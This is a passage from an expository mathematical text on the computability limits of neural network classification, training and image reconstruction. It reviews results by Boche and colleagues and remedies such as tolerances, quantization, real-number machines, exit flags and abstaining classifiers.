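The spike is $1/k$ high and its sides have slope $k^2$. For $k = 100$, it is 0.01 high with a slope of 10,000. A two-layer network with one input, three hidden neurons and no weight larger than $A$ has a slope of at most $3A^2$, so it needs a weight of at least 57 to produce this spike. For $k = 10{,}000$, the spike is only 0.0001 high but requires a weight above 5,700.

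A learning algorithm is a computable function from data to weights, so it is continuous. The size of a continuous function's output on a closed and bounded region of real numbers never exceeds some bound $M$. All data from these spikes lie in one such region, since the inputs are bounded and the outputs are between 0 and 1, so the algorithm never returns weights larger than $M$ for these data. But a steep enough spike requires weights larger than $M + \varepsilon$.

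Well-chosen data does not solve the problem, because the algorithm in the theorem must return weights for every list of $n$ samples. Given samples at the foot and the tip of the spike, a person could find the slope by dividing the height by the horizontal distance between them. That division is undefined for lists in which the two inputs coincide, and the algorithm must handle those lists too.

The published proof instead compares pairs of networks with nearly equal functions and distant weights, drawing on earlier work by Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender. It has two gaps. It uses the same sample points for both networks in a pair, although the theorem lets each network have its own, and it assumes that a single bound on the algorithm's sensitivity holds for all data at once. The argument with spikes avoids both problems, but it works only for learning algorithms that accept all real numbers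 as data. A computable function defined only on the numbers with a representation can be unbounded even within an interval, so in that case the theorem needs the extra assumption that bounded data lead to bounded weights.

Even with that repair, the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. An algorithm that returned the zero function instead of the spike $s_k$ would have badly wrong weights, but its output would be off by at most $1/k$. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function. They also prove that if a small error is acceptable, some learning algorithm matches the training data of every network of the given shape.

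In *Computability of Optimizers* (2023), Lee, Boche and Kutyniok prove a related result about training: no algorithm can always find the loss-minimising weights of a certain shallow network, or even approximate them to any desired accuracy. Boche and colleagues later describe this as proof that no algorithm can reach near-optimal training loss on every data set, but the original claim covers only the weights, and the paper notes that the network's function may still be approximable.

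*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves a result that matters more to users because it concerns the network's behaviour. The paper considers simple classification problems for which accurate and stable networks provably exist. A network is unstable if tiny changes to an input can change its answer. The paper proves that, for many of these problems, any procedure that trains networks with the activation function $\rho$ and a fixed architecture will produce a network that is inaccurate or unstable. This leaves open whether a designer could do better by varying the architecture.

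### Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

A medical scanner often takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, because measurements cost time and money. The usual model of this situation is

$$y = Ax + e,$$

where $x$ is the unknown image written as a list of $N$ numbers, $y$ is the list of $m$ measurements, $A$ is a matrix that describes how the scanner works, and $e$ is noise. Since $m$ is smaller than $N$, many images fit the same measurements, and a reconstruction method needs a rule for choosing among them. Two common rules favour images with few non-zero entries. They do this by keeping the sum of the absolute values of the entries, $\|x\|_1$, small:

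$$\text{basis pursuit:}\quad \text{minimise } \|x\|_1 \text{ subject to } \|Ax - y\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

$$\text{lasso:}\quad \text{minimise } \lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax - y\|_2.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, and the parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ control how much disagreement with the measurements the rule tolerates.

Boche and colleagues treat the minimiser as the correct answer and ask how closely a computable function can approximate it when it receives both $A$ and $y$. They find that the worst-case error cannot fall below a fixed amount:

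| Rule | Parameter range | Inputs | Worst-case error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| basis pursuit | $0 < \varepsilon < 1/4$ | $A$ and $y$ of bounded size | 1/4 |
| lasso | $0 < \lambda < 5/4$, a fraction | $A$ and $y$ of bounded size | 1/8 |
| either | $0 < \varepsilon < 1/4$ or $0 < \lambda < 1$, a fraction | certain well-conditioned problems | 1/10 |

The bounds in the first two rows hold on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs, so the failure doesn't depend on extremely large numbers. They apply to any kind of model, not only neural networks.

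A two-pixel image with a single measurement shows what goes wrong. Let $y = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $A = (a_1, a_2)$, with both coefficients positive. Basis pursuit minimises $|x_1| + |x_2|$ subject to $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 \ge 0.8$. If the coefficients differ, the solution puts all the brightness into the pixel with the larger one. The reconstruction is therefore approximately $(0.8, 0)$ for $A = (1.001, 1)$ but approximately $(0, 0.8)$ for $A = (1, 1.001)$. If the coefficients are equal, every way of dividing the brightness between the two pixels is a minimiser.

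Suppose a program receives approximations of $A$, and every reply for both coefficients is 1. After finitely many requests, it must return some image. The same replies would be permitted if $a_1$ were very slightly larger or very slightly smaller than $a_2$. The correct images in these two cases are about 1.13 apart, so the program's answer is at least about 0.56 away from one of them. The bounds in the table are smaller, but Boche and colleagues note that the constants in these bounds could be improved.

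Such a problem can still be well-conditioned because a condition number measures how sensitive the solution is to arbitrarily small changes in the input. At $A = (1.001, 1)$, a change of less than 0.0005 in each coefficient can't alter which of them is larger, so the reconstruction barely moves, and the condition number is at most 1. The condition number is also at most 1 if the coefficients differ by only a billionth, but a change of a billionth in each can then move all the brightness from one pixel to the other. A low condition number therefore doesn't limit the effect of measurement errors of a fixed size.

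Iterative methods, which improve an image step by step, don't avoid the difficulty. Some provably converge to the minimiser, but Boche and colleagues conclude that no program can determine, for every input and every error bound, a step at which the image is accurate enough for the method to stop. The alarm that revises its signal had the same defect, since it always settled on the right answer but nobody could tell when it had done so.

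The theorem's implications for an actual scanner are less clear. It rules out a single program that handles every matrix of a given size, but a hospital mostly needs a program for one fixed matrix, which Boche and colleagues grant is a much easier task. The theorem also concerns the distance to the minimiser rather than to the patient's anatomy. With $A = (1.001, 1)$, the "wrong" image $(0, 0.8)$ fits the measurement as well as the right one does, and its total brightness exceeds the minimum by less than 0.001. The measurement gives no reason to think that the "wrong" image is further from the truth. Boche and colleagues accept that their results cover only these two ways of posing the problem, but consider it highly unlikely that a completely new approach would avoid the limits.

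Colbrook, Antun and Hansen had already proved a limit on training for such problems in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). According to Boche and colleagues, the result shows that for every whole number $K$ greater than 2, there are sets of inputs on which every learning algorithm produces networks with at most $K - 1$ correct digits. These inputs are also well-conditioned. Boche and colleagues classify the result as a Type 2 failure because suitable networks exist but training cannot find them.

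The limit holds for randomised as well as deterministic training. This matters because practical training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. A randomised algorithm could still find a good network by luck, so the limit has to apply to its chance of success, as it did for the alarm that tosses coins.

The result is more worrying when $K$ is small. If $K$ is 3, no algorithm can be relied on for a third digit, and the error might be visible in an image. If $K$ is 12, eleven digits may still be attainable, which is far more than a scanner needs. The theorem shows that problems with a barrier at each of these levels exist, but the builder of a particular scanner would still have to find out whether its reconstruction problem has such a barrier, and at which digit.

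### Is deep learning to blame?

The argument about the alarm involved no neural network or training data, so a critic could fairly object that these failures come from jumps in the function to be computed and have nothing to do with deep learning.

Boche and colleagues largely agree. They attribute the Type 1 failure to the final step of a neural classifier, which turns the network's continuous output into a class. They argue that if a problem has no computable solution, switching to deep learning won't provide one. The objection is therefore right about the cause, but it doesn't weaken the impossibility results for classification and inverse problems. An engineer who wants a guaranteed alarm can't get one by writing the program by hand either.

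The failure on inverse problems seems to come mainly from incomplete information about an input close to a jump, which better arithmetic can't supply. Boche and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of the problems' structure and that of digital machines. But they also report that the limits found by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen persist on an idealised machine that calculates exactly with real numbers, if it receives only approximate inputs. With exact inputs, the barriers to solving these inverse problems disappear.

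The objection about jumps in the ground truth doesn't apply to the network-recovery theorem, because the spikes are continuous functions that a computer can evaluate to any precision. The difficulty there is in getting from data to weights, since tiny differences in a network's outputs can require huge differences in its weights. But the theorem only rules out exact recovery, so it matters less to users, who care about outputs and can tolerate small errors.

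### Does a single bad input matter?

If the pressure varies continuously and at random, the probability that it is exactly 0 is zero, so it is unclear why this input should matter in practice.

A program that always answers will also be wrong at some pressures near the limit, but the range of those pressures can be tiny. The one-request alarm from the previous section, with $k = 30$ instead of 10, can be wrong only if the pressure is within $2^{-30}$ of the limit. If all pressures between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the probability of an error is less than one in a billion. Requesting more digits reduces it further.

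Boche and colleagues give two replies to the suggestion to measure the set of inputs on which an algorithm fails. One is that no established theory of algorithms exists for this purpose. This reply is not very convincing, since their own appendix describes a candidate, *recursive approximability*. It requires an algorithm that always stops and, for any $n$ chosen in advance, is wrong only on a set of inputs of size below $2^{-n}$. The alarm can meet this requirement.

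Their other, stronger reply is that the size of the failure set describes the algorithm's performance over the whole domain, whereas they want a guarantee for the particular input at hand. An operator who hears the alarm wants to know whether this signal is right. A tiny overall error rate makes an error very unlikely but doesn't rule it out. An algorithm can sometimes do better by marking the answers that may be wrong.

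Critical inputs can also be more common than the objection assumes. A control system may hold the pressure at exactly the limit for hours, which makes the critical input the most common one. An attacker who can influence the pressure may deliberately set it to the limit. For images, nobody knows how often real photographs fall close to the boundary between two classes. In the inverse problem with two pixels, randomly drawn coefficients would be equal with probability zero, but engineers design the matrix and may well give both pixels the same weight.

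The Type 1 result for classification thus holds whatever the probabilities are, but it matters little in practice where inputs near the boundary are rare and an occasional error is tolerable. The theorems on training may also matter little in practice, because they establish only that each algorithm fails on at least one network or set of inputs. Boche and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far non-computability limits practical performance. They accept that less strict measures, such as statistical testing, will have to suffice where strict guarantees are unavailable.

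## Changing the problem so that correctness can be guaranteed

The impossibility results assume that inputs vary continuously, that each input has one right answer, that only exact recovery of a network counts as success, that inputs are real numbers, and that the computer is a Turing machine. An engineer can sometimes change these conditions. Changing one can make a guarantee possible, but that guarantee is weaker than the one originally sought or rests on a new assumption.

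### Keeping the classes apart

A program can tell apart the two separated classes in the previous section, the numbers between 0 and 1 and the numbers between 2 and 3, with one request for $x$ with an error below 1/2. The reply is below 1.5 if $x$ is in the lower class and above 1.5 if it is in the upper one. In general, if the classes are a distance $g$ apart, an error below $g/2$ is small enough.

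On a bounded set of inputs, a gap of known width between the classes makes the classification computable. A programmer can divide the set into finitely many cells, so small that no cell together with its immediate surroundings contains members of two classes, and store the class of each cell in a table. On an unbounded set, the classification can be uncomputable even with such a gap. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from $2n$ to $2n+1$ for every whole number $n$, and the class of each interval depends on whether the $n$-th Turing machine ever halts. The intervals are all at least 1 apart, but a program that classified them correctly would solve the halting problem.

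For the alarm, the managers would have to guarantee that the pressure never lies between, say, −0.01 and 0. But a pressure that rises gradually to the limit passes through every value in that range, so the assumption is false exactly when the plant needs the alarm. The assumption is more plausible for a switch with two positions. For photographs, nobody knows the width of the gap. A developer can measure the distance between the closest training images of two classes, but a new image may lie between them. The program will classify that image too, without warning that the guarantee doesn't cover it.

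### Accepting either answer near the limit

The managers may not care which signal the alarm gives when the pressure is extremely close to the limit. They could choose a tolerance $d$ and accept either signal within it:

$$F_d(x) = \begin{cases} \{1\} & \text{if } x \ge d,\\ \{0, 1\} & \text{if } -d < x < d,\\ \{0\} & \text{if } x \le -d. \end{cases}$$

A multivalued function assigns each input a non-empty set of acceptable outputs. *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022) defines such a function as computable if a program can turn any representation of $x$ into a representation of some acceptable output, no matter which.

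A program for $F_d$ tests in parallel whether $x$ is above $-d$ and whether $x$ is below $d$. It stops at the first confirmation, sounding the alarm if $x$ is above $-d$ and staying silent if $x$ is below $d$. Either test may run forever on some pressures, but at least one always finishes. When $d = 0.01$, a single request for $k = 7$ is enough, because the permitted error is then about 0.0078. If the reply is at least 0, $x$ must be above −0.01, and if the reply is negative, $x$ must be below 0.01.

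This alarm may stay silent at a pressure slightly above the limit, which the managers may find unacceptable. They can avoid this by moving the whole tolerance below the limit. If the program sounds the alarm whenever the reply is at least −0.01, the alarm always sounds at or above the limit and never at or below −0.02. The only drawback is an occasional false alarm between −0.02 and the limit.

Tests of this kind are standard in software for exact real arithmetic. *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020) explains that no program can always decide whether $x$ is less than $y$, but that programs can compute a "finite precision test". It reports that Müller built a similar test into the exact real arithmetic package iRRAM, and that this test can often replace the uncomputable test of whether $x$ is positive.

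With the tolerance, the program's signal cannot depend only on the pressure. If it did, the program would compute an ordinary function from the interval to the two signals. By the halving argument in the previous section, such a function must be constant, but the alarm has to sound at $d$ and stay silent at $-d$. Every correct program for $F_d$ must therefore give different signals for two representations of some pressure. *Semantics, Specification Logic, and Hoare Logic of Exact Real Computation* (2016) calls this "nonextensional computation". *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) likewise describes a non-extensional notion of computability, in which a function's value may depend on the sequence of fractions that represents $x$.

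The one-request alarm with $k = 10$ was opaque in this sense, but it is correct on every input if the managers accept a tolerance of 0.001.

Boche and colleagues would not count it as a solution, because they call a multivalued problem algorithmically solvable only if some computable function selects one acceptable output for each input, and no such function exists for $F_d$. They acknowledge that an algorithm might still meet a looser criterion, based on the distance to the set of solutions, and that the definition of transparency would then need adjusting. One natural adjustment is to require that every representation lead to an acceptable output, and to publish which outputs are acceptable. An operator who knows the tolerance can then rely on each signal and conclude, for example, that the pressure is above $-d$ if the alarm sounds.

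Any device that uses the signal must also handle the tolerance. If the alarm controls a valve, the valve's program must work with either signal near the limit. *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* notes that computability may not be preserved when multivalued functions are combined under a rule that requires the second to accept at least one, rather than all, of the first's possible outputs, though this rule may seem more natural.

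A classifier can use the same method to choose between nearly equal scores. Suppose a class is acceptable if its score is within $\delta$ of the highest. The program computes every score to within $\delta/2$ and chooses the class with the highest computed score. It always reaches an answer, even if two scores are exactly equal, but in that case the answer may depend on how the machine rounded them.

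For image reconstruction, it helps to tolerate a small excess in total brightness. Accepting any of the equally good images isn't enough, because in the two-pixel example, a program that can't tell which coefficient is larger still can't be sure which pixel should get the brightness. Suppose the hospital accepts any image that fits the measurement and exceeds the minimum brightness by at most 0.01. A program can then request both coefficients to within $2^{-10}$ and put all the brightness into the pixel with the larger reply, adding slightly more than the reply suggests so that the image is sure to fit. For coefficients near 1, the excess stays below 0.002.

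### Accepting an error in the learned network

No algorithm can always recover a network's exact weights from examples of its behaviour. But a user who cares only about the network's outputs may accept small errors in them. Boche and colleagues fix a computable activation function, a network shape, a number of examples $n$ and an error $\varepsilon$. They state that some algorithm can then take any $n$ examples from any network of that shape and return weights that reproduce each of those examples to within $\varepsilon$.

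The algorithm lists all networks of the given shape whose weights are fractions, one after another. For each network, it estimates the error on every example to within $\varepsilon/4$, and it returns the first network whose estimates are all below $\varepsilon/2$. The true errors are then below $3\varepsilon/4$. The search always ends because fractions come arbitrarily close to the unknown weights, so some network on the list has errors below $\varepsilon/4$ on all the examples.

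This search can return different networks for the same data. If a network's error is close to $\varepsilon/2$, the program may accept it with one set of approximations and reject it with another. The theorem, however, requires a computable function from data to weights, and such a function must return the same weights for every representation of the data. The published proof therefore establishes recovery only in the multivalued sense, with the same loss of transparency as in the tolerant alarm.

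Boche and colleagues point out that the algorithm is impractical and that its guarantee covers only the training data. A network with ten weights, each a multiple of 0.1 between −1 and 1, already has about 17 trillion possible settings. If only the training examples matter, a program could store them and look up the answers.

A guarantee for other inputs needs a limit on how quickly the networks' outputs can change. Suppose the unknown network has a slope of at most $L$, the learned network has a slope of at most $M$, and the error on the training data is at most $\varepsilon/2$. At a distance $r$ from a training input, the error is then at most

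$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} + r(L + M),$$

which is no more than $\varepsilon$ if $r \le \varepsilon / (2(L+M))$. Boche and colleagues use this argument to prove a guarantee near the training data for networks whose weights stay below a known bound. (Their formula for the radius assumes that the slope grows in proportion to the largest weight. In a two-layer network it can grow with the square of that weight, so the true radius may have to be smaller.)

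If both slopes are at most 10 and the permitted error is 0.1, the radius is 0.0025. Then 400 evenly spaced examples cover the interval from −1 to 1, which is manageable. For an image with 784 pixels, each scaled to the same interval, covering all possible images would take more than $10^{2040}$ examples.

Both theorems also assume that the right answers come from a network of the chosen shape. For other data, the search may never end unless one first establishes that a network of that shape fits well enough. If the search is instead for the network with the smallest loss, the impossibility result of Lee, Boche and Kutyniok applies again.

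An alarm program needs some tolerance in the position of the limit that triggers it. Allowing a small error in its output doesn't help. As Boche and colleagues note, approximating a classifier with numbered classes to within less than 1/2 is as hard as computing it exactly, since rounding the approximation gives the right class.

### Replacing real numbers by a grid

A program can't always confirm that two real numbers are equal, but it can easily do so for whole numbers. Quantization replaces real numbers with values from a fixed grid, as digital sensors and image files already do. If the sensor reports the pressure in thousandths, the alarm has only 2,001 possible inputs, and a program can compare each one with 0 exactly.

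Boche and colleagues prove that every classification on a bounded grid is computable, because a program can store the right class for each input in a table. The result is correct but of little practical use, because the table can be too large to build. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, it needs $256^{784}$ entries, or about $10^{1888}$, while the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms.

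The result also does not help anyone fill in the table. Any function with finitely many inputs and whole-number values is computable, even if nobody knows the values. For example, a function might have only one possible input and return 1 if some unproved mathematical conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. Either the program that always returns 1 or the program that always returns 0 computes this function, but nobody knows which. Likewise, if every small image has a correct class, some program classifies all of them correctly, but an engineer may have no way to find or recognise that program.

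If the grid is unbounded, a correct program may not exist, as the halting problem shows. Boche and colleagues expect, but have not formally proved, that such failures are much rarer there than on the real numbers, where almost any boundary between classes causes one.

They also prove two theorems about learning networks whose weights and data are whole numbers. One gives a program that takes any data set produced by such a network and returns a network that matches every training example exactly. The program again searches through a list of networks, but it can now check whether outputs are equal, so no error $\varepsilon$ is needed. The guarantee still covers only the training inputs, unless they include every input in the domain.

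The other theorem states that there is a learning algorithm such that, for every network with whole-number weights, there exists a data set from which the algorithm recovers the network's function on all inputs. This sounds much stronger than it is, because someone who already knows the network can choose the data set. The proof works by hiding the network's weights in a training input.

Suppose the network is a single neuron with weights 3 and 7 and bias 2. These numbers can be packed into one:

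$$2^3 \cdot 3^7 \cdot 5^2 = 437{,}400.$$

The algorithm takes 437,400 as input, factorises it, and reads off the weights and the bias. It does not use the neuron's outputs, so the theorem can allow any activation function, even one that no program can compute. The algorithm would learn nothing from data that someone had merely collected.

Boche and colleagues present this theorem as the negation of their impossibility theorem for real weights, but the two theorems also allow different inputs. The impossibility theorem confines the inputs to a bounded region, while the theorem for whole numbers allows inputs of any size. The trick doesn't depend on quantization, because if real inputs could also be of any size, and there were enough of them, a data set could list the weights as its inputs and an algorithm could copy them.

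Quantization also requires converting the real pressure to a value on the grid, which can introduce errors. If a sensor rounds to the nearest hundredth, a pressure of −0.004 becomes 0 and the alarm sounds when it should stay silent. In effect, the sensor and the exact program together form another tolerant alarm, with the sensor's error as the tolerance.

No program can correctly report, for every real pressure, whether the quantized alarm gives the right signal. Such a checker would give a yes-or-no answer on an interval without gaps, so by the halving argument it would have to give the same answer at every pressure. But the quantized alarm is right at 0.5 and wrong at −0.004.

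Boche and colleagues explain the difficulty differently, arguing that a checker would make it possible to compute the original function, which is assumed not to be computable. Their argument holds if the approximation is computable and the checker returns yes everywhere, because the approximation then computes the original to within the permitted error. But a checker can also return no everywhere. For example, a constant output of 10 is a bad approximation of the alarm at every pressure, and a program can easily report that.

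Their formal proposition about rounding is false as stated. The proposition is that if $f$ is not computable, no program can determine for every $x$ whether $f(x)$ is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the value of $f$ at the nearest whole number. For a counterexample, let $f$ be 0 up to and including 1/2, and 1 above it. Both the preprint by Boche and colleagues and the journal version round 1/2 to 0, so rounding the input never changes the value of this $f$. A program that always answers yes is therefore correct, although $f$ is not computable.

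Conversely, no checker exists for the computable function $f(x) = x$, because it would have to determine whether $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a whole number. The difficulty is that the checker's output jumps between yes and no, whether or not $f$ is computable.

A mathematical proof can sometimes certify a quantized problem that a checker can't. If $f$ has a slope of at most $L$, rounding the input to a grid with spacing $h$ changes the output by at most $Lh/2$ for every input. The alarm has no such bound because its ground truth is discontinuous.

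### Changing the machine

The impossibility results also assume a Turing machine. *Reliable AI* (Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) explains that the results still hold for digital quantum computers, because a Turing machine can simulate them. A quantum computer may solve some problems much faster, but it can't compute a function that a Turing machine can't.

Blum, Shub and Smale proposed a more powerful model in 1989. Each memory cell of a *Blum-Shub-Smale machine* holds a real number with all its digits. In one step, the machine can add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers exactly, or compare them and choose its next step based on the result. The alarm takes one comparison with 0. Each real number has only one representation, itself, so the Munich group's transparency condition always holds.

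In *Reliable AI*, Bacho and colleagues use the pseudoinverse of a matrix to show what the exact comparison adds. The pseudoinverse extends the ordinary inverse to matrices that don't have one. For a single number $a$, it is $1/a$ if $a$ is not 0, and 0 if $a$ is 0. Its value grows without limit as $a$ approaches 0 but is 0 when $a$ equals 0, so no Turing machine can compute it for all inputs. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can, because it checks whether $a$ equals 0 and returns 0 or $1/a$ accordingly.

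The Munich group's *Inverse Problems Are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022) applies the model to image reconstruction. In the two-pixel example, the machine compares the two coefficients exactly and puts all the brightness into the pixel with the larger one, or into either pixel if they are equal. For larger images with real entries, Boche and colleagues rewrite basis pursuit as minimising a polynomial subject to polynomial equations and inequalities, a problem for which an exact algorithm already exists. A single machine handles every matrix of a given size and can take the permitted disagreement $\varepsilon$ as an input.

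The lasso rule from the previous section is harder, because it minimises an expression that contains a Euclidean length, and hence a square root. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can't compute square roots exactly. The reason is that every sequence of steps that ends in an answer computes a ratio of two polynomials, $p(x)/q(x)$. A program has only countably many such sequences, but there are uncountably many positive inputs, so at least one sequence must handle infinitely many of them. If it returned the correct square root each time, then

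$$x\,q(x)^2 = p(x)^2$$

would hold for infinitely many $x$, and the two polynomials would have to be identical. But the left side has an odd degree and the right side an even one.

Like a Turing machine, a Blum-Shub-Smale machine can approximate the square root of 2 to any precision, by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The root counts as uncomputable only because the definition requires the machine to output it exactly after finitely many steps. *Abstract computation over first-order structures. Part IIa* (2025) shows that square roots become computable if the machine may guess a number and then check it. This makes sense as mathematics, but no physical device can be relied on to guess correctly.

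Boche and colleagues avoid the square root by changing the problem. In basis pursuit, the length appears only in a constraint, so they can square both sides. For the lasso, they replace the length with its square, which gives a different but also common rule. Problems with complex numbers, which are usual in magnetic resonance imaging, need further changes because the absolute value of a complex number is itself a square root. One solution is to replace the sum of absolute values with a polynomial that is close to it on a bounded region. The resulting image may differ from the basis pursuit image, and Boche and colleagues give no bound on the difference. They also warn that the exact algorithms may be far too slow to be practical.

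The main objection is that nobody may be able to build such a machine. It would have to distinguish a pressure of exactly 0 from one of $-10^{-100}$, and any physical device has noise. Boche and colleagues accept that noise complicates or even prevents exact computation, and call the model "strongly idealized". Even a perfect machine would help little if its inputs came from an ordinary sensor, since the same limits apply when the inputs are only approximate. Bacho and colleagues describe their positive results as "entirely theoretical".

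It isn't clear that this is the right model of analog computing, in which continuous physical quantities such as voltages represent numbers directly. Boche and colleagues note that no model of analog computing is as universally accepted as the Turing machine is for digital computing. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), for example, cites decades of work on another model, the general purpose analog computer, which is closely linked to differential equations. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* describes a more exotic and more powerful nondeterministic model that can compute the alarm's ground truth, but like the machine that guesses square roots, it isn't a design for a device.

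Recent work on analog hardware gives little reason to expect exact arithmetic. Much of it concerns neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of nerve cells and may be analog, digital or a mixture. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) reports that analog memory devices add noise when they multiply matrices, and that many designs try to compensate for it. The paper criticises this compensation for sacrificing the hardware's benefits, and considers whether unreliable components can compute reliably.

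*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists several related publications on training networks to tolerate noisy analog computation. It lists another on the "non-associativity" of analog computations, meaning that the result can depend on how the hardware groups the operations. Floating-point sums have the same problem, so switching from digital to analog arithmetic doesn't automatically remove it.

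Saving energy is a stronger reason to build analog hardware. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) reports that analog and biological computers promise thousandfold savings. It only postulates that analog systems could be more trustworthy than digital ones by some measures, and it names noise as a remaining challenge.

An analog alarm that compares a noisy voltage with a reference voltage would behave much like the tolerant digital alarm. Near the limit, it would sometimes sound and sometimes stay silent at the same pressure. If the noise never exceeds a known bound, that bound is the tolerance $d$, and the guarantee is the same as for the digital program. If the noise has no bound, as in the usual bell-curve model, no tolerance is wide enough to rule out a wrong signal, and the engineer can only state how likely one is.

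## Guarantees for single answers: abstaining and supplying proofs

When no program can be right on every input, an engineer can still try to guarantee the answers a system does give. The system could abstain whenever its answer might be wrong, or supply each answer with a proof that the user can check.

### A perfect warning

An exit flag is an algorithm's signal that its answer to the present input may be wrong. Boche and colleagues study a perfect version. Let $f$ be the ground truth, $\hat f$ a computable approximation of it, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. The flag is the function

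$$\Gamma_\varepsilon(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |f(x) - \hat f(x)| < \varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An output of 1 means that the answer is good enough, and 0 is the warning.

On a domain without gaps, they conclude, an approximation with a computable flag exists if and only if some computable function stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every input. One direction is immediate, since such a function can serve as $\hat f$ and its flag is always 1. For the other direction, the flag has only two possible outputs, so by the halving argument it must give the same output everywhere. If that output is 1, $\hat f$ itself is accurate on every input. (The output could also be 0 everywhere, as with the alarm approximation that always returns 10. The theorem therefore needs the extra condition that $\hat f$ is accurate on at least one input.)

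So an approximation can have a perfect flag only if it never needs one. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, the alarm has no useful approximation with a perfect flag, because no program can approximate its ground truth that closely. This makes it less surprising that detecting one's own failures can be as hard as being correct.

Boche and colleagues add that if $f$ is computable, a program can compute the flag for any $\varepsilon$. This is true for a well-chosen approximation of $f$ but not for every approximation, as the earlier example of rounding $f(x) = x$ to whole numbers showed.

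### Confirming only the good answers

A one-sided flag has an easier job. It must output 1 whenever the answer is accurate, but on other inputs it may run forever. Boche and colleagues illustrate it with the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and the approximation

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(x).$$

This curve rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For positive $x$, its error is $1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(x)$, which is below $\varepsilon$ exactly when $x$ is greater than $x_0 = 1/\tan(\pi\varepsilon/2)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $x_0$ is about 6.31. A program can request increasingly accurate approximations of $x$ and output 1 as soon as they show that $x$ is above $x_0$ or below $-x_0$. If $x$ lies between these bounds, the program never stops.

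The example depends on the convention that the sign of 0 is 1, as it is for the alarm. Mathematicians usually set it to 0, which is also the value of $\hat f(0)$. With that choice, the approximation is exactly right at 0 and wrong everywhere nearby, and no program can confirm such an isolated good answer, since it would have to confirm that $x$ equals 0.

Replacing $x$ by $1000x$ makes the curve steeper and reduces $x_0$ to 0.0063. A larger factor reduces it further, but never to 0.

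An operator can't wait forever for a flag, so the program needs a deadline, after which a missing confirmation counts as a warning. Every bad answer will then come with a warning, as will some good ones.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel have asked whether a machine can recognise that it can't handle a task and ask a human for help. Boche and colleagues connect this question to exit flags. They conclude that digital hardware cannot run the algorithms Kahneman and Abbeel have in mind, because no program detects every failure, but this is too strong. The program with a deadline detects every failure of the arctangent approximation, though it also gives some needless warnings. The theorem rules out only a flag with no missed failures and no needless warnings, and someone who wants a robot to ask for help would probably tolerate a few unnecessary requests.

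### Classifiers that may give no answer

Suppose the alarm's sensor is off by at most 0.01. If the reading is at least 0.01, the pressure is at or above the limit, and the alarm sounds. If the reading is below −0.01, the pressure is below the limit, and the alarm stays silent. For readings in between, the program lights a lamp and leaves the decision to an operator. Whenever the lamp is off, the program's decision is correct. If the readings are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the lamp lights for 0.02/2, or 1%, of them.

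A more accurate sensor makes the lamp light less often. With an error of $2^{-20}$, the lamp lights for about one reading in a million. But if a control system holds the pressure at the limit, the lamp may stay on for hours. Passing the decision to a person helps only if the person can get information the program doesn't have, for example from a second gauge.

By the halving argument, even this program's behaviour can't depend on the pressure alone. At some pressures the lamp lights for one permitted reading and not for another. But unlike with the tolerant alarm, two readings of the same pressure never lead to opposite signals.

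Crook, Morgan and colleagues, in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, build a general theory of classifiers of this sort. They define a classifier as returning either one of finitely many classes or nothing, written $\bot$. Returning nothing can mean that the program never stops. Their example is the support vector machine, which separates two classes by a flat boundary. It returns a different class on each side and nothing on the boundary. The Munich group's definition counts a missing answer at the boundary as a failure, but Crook and colleagues treat it as a legitimate outcome, which makes many questions about classifiers computable.

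One of these questions is whether a classifier returns a given class everywhere in a region. Their program answers 1 if it does and 0 if the classifier returns a different class somewhere in the region. Otherwise it gives no answer. Take the alarm as a classifier with no answer at exactly 0, and ask whether it returns "sound" throughout a range of pressures:

| Range | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
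| 0.1 to 1 | 1 | it returns "sound" everywhere |
| −0.1 to 1 | 0 | it returns "stay silent" at −0.05, for example |
| 0 to 1 | none | it returns "sound" everywhere except at 0, where it returns nothing |

The program can confirm a statement about infinitely many pressures because the classifier reaches each answer after finitely many requests, so each answer also holds in a small interval around that pressure. Finitely many such intervals are enough to cover a closed and bounded range, and the program searches for a set that does. Meanwhile, it tries individual pressures in case one of them gives the other class. (The next section covers practical methods for proving things about whole regions.)

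A related program takes an input and a distance $r$ and checks whether the classifier returns the same class for every input within that distance. Crook and colleagues suggest running it in a self-driving car to check whether the car can trust its classifier on the current input. A failed check is useful because, if the sensors are accurate only to within $r$, it shows that the measurement is too imprecise to determine the class. A passed check is less informative, since a classifier that called every traffic light green would always pass.

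They also propose a check on the training data. The data are *dense* at an input if adding up to $N$ examples, all at least $\varepsilon$ away from it, could not change the class that the trained classifier gives it. Otherwise, the data are *sparse* there. For example, suppose a learner copies the label of the closest training example. If it has an example at 0.30 and the new input is 0.31, no additional example 0.05 or more away can change the answer, so the data are dense at 0.31 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A system could abstain wherever its data are sparse, because its answer there depends on which examples somebody happened to collect.

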